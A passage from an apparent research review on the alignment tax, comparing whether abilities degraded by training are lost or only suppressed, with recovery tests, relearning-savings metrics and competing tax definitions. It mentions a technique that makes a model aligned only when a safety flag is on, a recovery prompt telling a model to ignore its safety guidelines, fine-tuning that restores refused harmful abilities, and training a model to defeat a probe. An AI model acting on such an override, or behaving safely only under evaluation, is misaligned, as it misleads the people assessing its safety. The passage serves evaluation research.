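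| Criterion | Test | Share recovered | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A changed prompt | Adding "Wait" when the model stopped early | 6.5% | Lost |
| Any method that leaves the weights alone | Blocking the end of the turn | −5% | Lost |
| Light fine-tuning | Five updates on worked solutions | 97% | Suppressed |

The three shares use slightly different baselines, but the contrast is far too large for that to matter. The first two verdicts are provisional, because Sheikh tried only these two training-free methods, and solved examples in the prompt might have done better. Even adding "Wait" only to responses without a boxed answer raised the share of the extra drop recovered from 6.5 percent to 21 percent.

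The right criterion depends on the question. A customer who can only prompt a closed model needs to know whether prompting can recover the ability. Someone asking whether training removed the ability needs the third criterion, because an ability that returns after a few updates on unrelated material must already have been in the weights.

### A working standard for recovery tests

A fair test uses the same elicitation on the damaged model and the comparison model. The instruction to hold back advice also helped GPT-4.1, so giving it only to GPT-5 exaggerated GPT-5's recovery. Unequal elicitation can also understate recovery. Adding "Wait" lowered the accuracy of most of Sheikh's undamaged models by 1.1 to 2.5 points, so adding it only for the drilled model would have made that model's remaining deficit look larger.

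The recovery data should not teach the skill or help with the test questions. Zheng and colleagues met both conditions by retraining on some invented people and testing on others. They also found recovery without any data from the old task. When they trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on a series of eight tasks, accuracy on a task could fall, sometimes to zero, and rise again while the model trained on later tasks.

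As a control, an undamaged model should receive the same recovery training. If it improves as much as the damaged one, the training is adding ability rather than restoring it. Sheikh's control was weak because the undamaged model had little room to improve on the test problems. Problems from AIME, a harder competition, would be a better test. After the stress test on instructions, the once-trained model solved 70.8 percent of 59 AIME problems and the drilled model solved 22.0 percent, so both had room to improve.

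Testers should also measure other skills before and after the recovery. When Cui and colleagues retrained their model on one problem, it solved that problem every time, but its average over the full set of tests fell from 80.2 to 78.5 percent. The examples that restored tool use in Goedel-Prover-V2 raised its score on one set of theorems from 21.5 to 25.8 percent but lowered it on another from 84.0 to 82.0 percent. Chung and colleagues also restored tool use by blending the model's weights with those of Qwen3-32B, but this made it much worse at proving theorems.

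Finally, researchers should fix the scoring rule and the threshold for a verdict before they see the results. When Sheikh blocked the end of the turn, choosing the rule afterwards could have justified almost any verdict. Changing the rule moved the recovery after the puzzles from −5 to 47 percent, and a third rule, which counted the first boxed answer in every response, gave 64 percent. The 64 percent is misleading because the third rule also lowered the model's accuracy before the stress test from 95.7 to 77.8 percent, which left a smaller gap to close.

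The thresholds should leave room for an undecided result. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) did this with image classifiers trained to forget one category of picture. They compared each classifier's internal activity with that of ten models that had never seen the category, and repeated the comparison on 10,000 random resamples of those ten. They recorded a leftover trace if the classifier fell outside the normal range in at least 95 percent of the resamples, no trace if it did so in 5 percent or fewer, and an inconclusive result for anything in between.

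Sheikh's experiment comes closest to this standard, although it tested the recovered models only on mathematics. The refusal experiments did not include a model that never had safety training. Research on the translation and safety-training cases has not reached the first step.

### Why a failed recovery proves less

One successful recovery is enough to show that a model kept an ability, provided the recovery data could not have taught it. Failed recovery attempts, like failed prompts, do not prove that the ability is gone, because there is always another method to try.

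Yong and colleagues are just as cautious about their own test, stating that finding no trace doesn't certify complete forgetting. They also show that a model's output can reveal little about its internal activity. One of their classifiers got 0 percent of the forgotten category right and 99 percent of the others, just like a model never trained on that category. Yet when it processed pictures from that category, its internal activity was less similar to that of models never trained on it than the original classifier's was. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, similarity to those models was 0.52 for this classifier and 0.58 for the original, while those models averaged 0.80 with one another.

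Probes have the same asymmetry. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (Rupa and Andy, 2026) explains that a probe that beats a suitable baseline sets a lower limit on what the model's activations contain. Failure doesn't set an upper limit, because a different probe might succeed.

A very low score can even be a success in disguise. A probe that gets 5 percent of yes-or-no labels right will get 95 percent right if the tester reverses its answers. Rupa and Andy found that training a model to defeat a probe can cause this reversal, which an auditor could mistake for erasure. For a probe with accuracy a, they therefore report

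max(a, 1 − a)

This correction also raises the scores of useless probes. In one test, the best corrected score across five layers was 0.929 or higher in about 5 percent of trials with randomly shuffled labels, so a score of 0.90 would not have been good evidence that the information was there.

A failed attempt still counts for something if the method usually works on suppressed abilities. Suppose a researcher thinks loss and suppression are equally likely, and a method restores 80 percent of suppressed abilities but no lost ones. After it fails, the probability of loss is

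0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 83 percent

If the method restores only 30 percent of suppressed abilities, the probability that the loss is real rises only to 59 percent. Researchers could estimate this success rate by trying the method on models with a skill hidden behind a password, where they know the ability is present.

### The cost of relearning

Critics of the fine-tuning criterion can object that a model will recover any ability if it gets enough training. This is a good reason to measure how much training the recovery took, and to compare it with what a model that never had the skill would need. Let N_damaged(δ) be the number of updates the damaged model needs to reach a score of δ, and N_new(δ) the number for an otherwise similar model that never had the skill, with the same data and settings. The savings are

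S(δ) = 1 − N_damaged(δ) / N_new(δ)

Savings near 1 mean the damaged model had kept nearly everything it needed, and savings near 0 mean it had to start again. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus used a similar measure in the nineteenth century to study his own memory, comparing how long he took to relearn a list with how long he first took to learn it.

In the next example, which uses invented numbers, three aligned models have become bad at translating French. A fourth model is similar but had no French in its pretraining data. All four train on the same translations until they reach a BLEU score of 25.

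| Model | Updates needed | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Never learned French | 2,000 | |
| Aligned model A | 40 | 1 − 40/2,000 = 0.98 |
| Aligned model B | 900 | 1 − 900/2,000 = 0.55 |
| Aligned model C | 1,900 | 1 − 1,900/2,000 = 0.05 |

All three aligned models eventually recover, so their final scores are identical. Model A had suppressed its French, model B had kept about half of what it needed, and model C had lost nearly all of its French.

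Real experiments rarely include the comparison model, but the robot experiment did. The suppressed skill returned, while a model that had never practiced it still failed every time. For Sheikh's drilled model, the nearest substitute is the multiplication task, which took 140 updates to teach, whereas restoring mathematics took five. That would give savings of about 0.96, but only as a rough indication, because the two tasks are so different.

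Yong and colleagues could train suitable comparison models from scratch because small image classifiers take little compute. They fine-tuned their classifiers on a few pictures from the forgotten category and counted the passes needed to reach 90 percent accuracy. They report that leftover traces helped the unlearned classifiers relearn faster. To make a similar comparison with large language models, researchers would have to remove a skill from the pretraining data or invent one that no model has seen.

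The number of updates is also a crude measure, because some examples teach much more than others. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure instead how much information a model absorbs from its training data. For n examples with inputs x_i and correct answers y_i, they calculate

EDL = Σ_i [ −log₂ p_{i−1}(y_i | x_i) ] − n · L

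Here p_{i−1} is the model just before it trains on example i, so the sum is the number of bits needed to specify all the correct answers using the model's predictions at each point. L is the average number of bits per answer needed to specify the correct answers to new questions using the final model's predictions. The difference is the amount of information the model has gained from the data through training.

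Suppose the damaged model needs 3 bits for each of the first 10 answers and 0.5 bits for each of the next 90, and the final model needs 0.5 bits for a new answer. The damaged model has then absorbed 30 + 45 − 50 = 25 bits. If a model that never had the skill needs 3 bits for each of the first 80 answers and 0.5 bits for each of the next 20, it has absorbed 240 + 10 − 50 = 200 bits. The savings in bits are 1 − 25/200, or about 0.88.

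Researchers can calculate this from ordinary training records without choosing a target score. The sum covers only the first pass through the data, so repeated passes don't inflate it. Donoway and colleagues also show, in simple theoretical cases, that a single example can remove many bits of uncertainty about a rule. A model could therefore learn a lot from ten refusals if the rule is as simple as declining anything that sounds harmful.

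The amount of training a model needs to relearn an ability provides positive evidence of loss, which failed prompts cannot. A loss should be called real when methods that recover suppressed abilities fail and the model needs about as much training to relearn the ability as a model that never had it. A further control is needed because earlier training may have made the damaged model slow to learn anything. Teaching both models an unrelated new skill would show whether it had.

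### Whether the difference is one of degree

Savings can take any value between 0 and 1, and a threshold such as Sheikh's 0.75 is a convention. On this view, "lost" and "suppressed" are only names for the two ends of a scale, and most regressions could lie between them.

Palit and colleagues give a reason to keep the two ideas apart. In their experiments, a single correction could reverse most of the common shift, but no single correction could reverse erosion, because it differed from fact to fact. They conclude that the balance between shift and erosion depends on whether new data move old memories together or apart. The two processes differ in kind, but both can affect the same set of facts, so loss of an ability made up of many facts is still a matter of degree.

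A single label describes some results well, such as those from Sheikh's four damaged models, which recovered almost completely. For a mixed case, such as the variety of a model's poems, it is more informative to report how much came back, by what method, and how much effort this took compared with teaching a model that never had the ability.

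## Counting the alignment tax under each reading

How much of an ability comes back, and with how much effort, also affects the size of the alignment tax. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the tax in the usual way:

tax = Φ(θ_pre; D) − Φ(θ_safe; D)

Here Φ is the score on a set of general tests D, θ_pre is the pretrained model and θ_safe is the same model after safety training.

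The formula has no term for the prompt, the sampling rule or the number of attempts. Testers usually keep all three the same for both models, so the result is a difference in default behavior under one setup. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues more generally that a capability claim describes only a testing configuration if it leaves out how the tester elicited the ability.

### Three quantities

Let S(M, e) be the score of model M under elicitation e, which covers the prompt, the sampling rule and any other help that leaves the weights alone. M₀ is the model before a stage of training, M₁ is the model after it, and d is the default setup. Three different quantities could then count as the tax:

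- Default tax = S(M₀, d) − S(M₁, d)
- Elicited tax = max_e S(M₀, e) − max_e S(M₁, e)
- Recovery cost = the least training that brings M₁'s best score within δ points of M₀'s

The elicited tax compares the two models when each is given the prompt that suits it best, provided the tester searches equally hard for both. It is always an estimate, because the tester may have missed a better prompt for either model. The recovery cost is measured in updates, examples or money, not in points. Any measured value is an upper limit, because another method might need less.

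These quantities can differ widely, as they do for Sheikh's drilled model, whose mathematical reasoning collapsed after brief instruction tuning. The table compares that model's score after the collapse with its own score before the tuning and with the once-trained model's score after the same tuning.

| Condition | Gap to its own earlier score | Gap to the once-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Both answer freely | 62 to 73 points | 9.7 points |
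| Tester opens the reasoning block for both | 36.1 points | 35.4 points |
| Best result for each without training | 23.7 points | 23.0 points |
| Drilled model gets five updates | 1.5 points | 0.8 points |

The top row gives a range because Sheikh reports only that the damaged models' free scores lie between 22.4 and 33.5 percent. The third row applies the "Wait" treatment only to the drilled model because "Wait" lowered the once-trained model's score. Blocking the end of the turn brought the drilled model to 74.1 percent in different software, which would reduce these gaps by about two more points.

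The default tax is therefore at least 62 points, and the elicited tax is about 24. If δ is 2 points, the recovery cost is five updates on 160 worked solutions. If δ is 1 point, 20 updates were not quite enough, though a test of 221 problems can't reliably measure such a small difference.

The gap to the once-trained model grows when the tester opens the reasoning block, because that model had only stopped reasoning by default. Its default tax was more than 60 points, but its elicited tax was about zero.

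### Who bears which cost

Someone who uses a hosted model with ordinary prompts faces the default tax. For a customer who can't train the model, a suppressed skill that would return after five training updates is much like a lost one. A better prompt helps only if the customer suspects the ability is there and looks for it. Opening the reasoning block also requires control over the first tokens of the reply, which a service may not allow.

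The developer can often repair the model once for everyone, so the recovery cost matters more to them. All the runs in Sheikh's paper cost about $2,437 in hosted computing at list prices, and the five updates were a tiny part of that. Finding the regression and checking that the repair hasn't damaged anything else may well cost more than the training.

People who evaluate dangerous abilities need to know the highest level of ability that someone could bring out of M₁, whatever M₀ could do, so they must count a suppressed ability as present. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's commitment to use prompting, fine-tuning and tools to "overcome model refusals, and avoid underestimating model capabilities". The assessment gave the developer half marks on this point because the framework did not show that these efforts would match a likely attacker's.

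Even a thorough search finds only a lower limit on what a model can do. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that developers should publish the result as a lower limit, along with the elicitation methods they used. Developers can keep monitoring how people use a hosted model, but they have no control over an open-weight model after release, so they have to do the elicitation beforehand.

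Developers can easily apply these measures inconsistently. One might dismiss a drop in mathematics because the ability is still in the weights, but treat a harmful ability as gone because the model refuses to show it. Light fine-tuning can bring back either ability, as the refusal experiments showed for harmful ones.

Different abilities can warrant different measures. Most users accept a model's default behavior, while an attacker tries to get around it. This difference supports using the default score for useful skills and the best elicited score for dangerous ones, which is the opposite of what the inconsistent developer does.

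Roitman's textbook lists a technique in which the developer trains a model to be aligned only when a safety flag is on, then turns the flag off for benchmarks. Using it for public results would make the problem worse, because developers could report a capability score measured with the flag off and a safety score measured with it on, although no user would have both at once. Roitman describes the technique as suitable only for research.

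### Knowledge, default behavior and execution

*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) measures several kinds of regression separately, using three groups of tests built on 28 existing benchmarks. CAN covers what a model can do when prompted well, including knowledge, reasoning and robustness to rewording or a change of language. WILL covers what it does by default, such as whether it attempts a task and how much it writes. HOW covers how reliably it follows instructions, uses tools and keeps to earlier commitments in a conversation.

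The researchers took seven instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 80 billion parameters and trained them further on a mix of general and legal or medical data. They used SFT, DPO or SFT followed by DPO. Each result is a percentage change from the model's score before this training.

SFT lowered scores by an average of 12.7 percent and DPO by about 2.5 percent when the amount of data, mix of subjects and learning rate were matched. Knowledge tests alone would have missed much of the damage. An 80-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 0.4 percent on MMLU-Pro after legal training but lost 16.4 percent on multilingual tests. The table shows some of the changes after SFT on the legal mix, averaged over model sizes.

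| Measure | Group | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills | CAN | −4.3% | −11.3% |
| Coverage of relevant information | WILL | −14.1% | −18.5% |
| Attempting tasks with missing details | WILL | −17.5% | −54.9% |
| Length of answers | WILL | −35.8% | −39.3% |
| Following instructions | HOW | −13.5% | −2.9% |
| Consistency across turns | HOW | −16.6% | −10.2% |

The largest drops in the table are in default behavior. Some may not be harmful, since shorter answers are worse only for people who want long ones. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that some changes are trade-offs, but they label any drop of more than 20 percent "catastrophic", including the drop in answer length.

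DPO after SFT reversed part of the damage. For the Llama models, coverage went from 14.1 percent below the original to 4.8 percent above it, and the loss in instruction following shrank from 13.5 to 1.7 percent. Performance in mathematics also partly recovered.

This suggests that SFT had suppressed some of these abilities, but it is a weak recovery test. The DPO stage used 126,000 preference examples, including general reasoning and coding, far more than light fine-tuning would use. It also used the original model as its reference, so it may have pulled the damaged model back towards behavior that SFT had removed.

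The CAN scores are not quite an elicited tax either, because a lower score can still reflect suppression. Thede and colleagues used the same method settings for every model and always took the most probable token. The experiments also concern specialization in law and medicine, not safety training, and some models refused fewer unsafe requests afterwards. However, replacing the legal mix with general post-training data did not consistently reduce the damage, so the subject matter alone doesn't explain it.

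### Which score to start from

Sun and colleagues' formula uses the pretrained model as its baseline, but their experiments use Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their results therefore leave out any drop in performance that instruction tuning had already caused. This is reasonable for measuring the tax from safety training alone. Measuring the tax from the whole process requires the base model's score, but a base model may do badly on prompts written for a chat model, which would make the tax look too small or even negative.

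A before-and-after comparison can also miss progress that safety training prevented. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, a separate group, use two definitions that differ on this point. Their main one is

T = max(0, J(θ₀) − J(θ))

where J is performance on reasoning tasks, θ₀ is the model before safety training and θ is the model after it. For a single update that trains on reasoning and safety together, they instead compare the result with the same update trained on reasoning alone:

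J(θ − ηβg_r) − J(θ − η(βg_r + g_s)) ≈ −η g_s · g_r

Here g_r and g_s are the gradients of the reasoning and safety errors, η is the learning rate, and β is the weight on reasoning. The update's tax is positive when the gradients conflict, meaning that a step that reduces the safety error would increase the reasoning error.

Suppose a model scores 60 percent before training, would reach 70 with reasoning training alone, and reaches 65 when safety training is added. The before-and-after tax is zero because the score did not fall, while the comparison with reasoning training alone gives a tax of 5 points. That second comparison isolates the effect of safety training, but over a whole run it requires training a second model. The gradient formula removes that requirement only for one small step at a time. The before-and-after comparison needs no second model and shows users whether the new version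 is worse than the one they had.

### Whether gains offset losses

Sun, Zhang and colleagues also report an "average gain" across four safety tests and six tests of general ability. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after SFT and DPO on safety data, it was 33.98 percent, even though all six general scores fell, by an average of 5.1 points. The score for following instructions dropped from 64.3 to 51.9 percent.

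The average is so high because it is a mean of relative changes. One safety score rose from 16.0 to 65.8 percent, a relative gain of 311 percent, which contributes 31 of the 34 points. Relative changes can exaggerate losses too. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the model fell from 3.3 to 0.5 percent. That is a drop of only 2.8 points, but it is 84 percent of the original score. Sun and colleagues call the average a compact summary and ask readers to rely on the individual scores.

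Averaging over general abilities alone is easier to defend. A company choosing one model for many kinds of work may reasonably accept a small loss on one kind for a larger gain on another. But the average can be far from the loss on every task. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, one round of preference training lowered scores by 0.55 points on extracting information from financial filings, about 3.5 on the JSON task and 30 on the router task. The average loss is about 11 points.

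The *SAVeR²* definition never gives a negative tax, so a gain in reasoning can't offset a loss elsewhere. But J is an average over reasoning tasks, so a gain in coding can still cancel a loss in mathematics. If these are the only two tasks, and one rises by 10 points while the other falls by 10, the tax is zero. Setting negative taxes to zero for each task before averaging gives 5 points instead. This version counts every loss, but it also counts random drops while ignoring random gains, so it gives a positive tax even when the model's underlying ability hasn't changed.

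### Recovery that weakens safety

Some methods recover an ability by giving up part of what alignment achieved. Roitman's example of a recovery prompt tells the model to ignore its safety guidelines and solve a mathematics problem step by step. Averaging the weights from before and after safety training has the same problem, as the next table shows. The table is calculated from Sun and colleagues' individual scores and also includes their own method, which removes the part of each safety update that would interfere with a sample of general skills.

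| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Average of four safety scores | Average loss on six general tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 55.8% | |
| After SFT and DPO | 88.4% | 5.1 points |
| With weight averaging | 77.6% | 2.4 points |
| With interfering updates removed | 87.8% | 1.9 points |

Weight averaging recovers more than half of the lost capability but gives up about a third of the gain in safety. Whether that recovery should reduce the tax depends on what the tax is meant to measure. If it is meant to show whether training erased an ability, any recovery counts, even one that leaves the model unsafe. If it is meant to show how much capability is lost in exchange for safety, subtracting this recovery is a mistake, because the recovery came from giving up some of that safety.

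One solution is to fix a safety level s and calculate

T(s) = S(M₀) − the highest S(M) among versions M with safety of at least s

When the required safety level s is 85 percent, weight averaging doesn't qualify. The tax is at most 1.9 points, because one version reached that level of safety while losing 1.9 points. That version is a separately trained copy, so it shows how much loss the developer could have avoided but doesn't show how much the damaged model can recover.

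Developers also need to retest refusal after light fine-tuning before they subtract the recovered points from the alignment tax. Sheikh tested the repaired models only on mathematics, and they came from a base model that had no safety training. In an aligned model, the same five updates might also weaken refusal, as training on harmless instructions did in other experiments.
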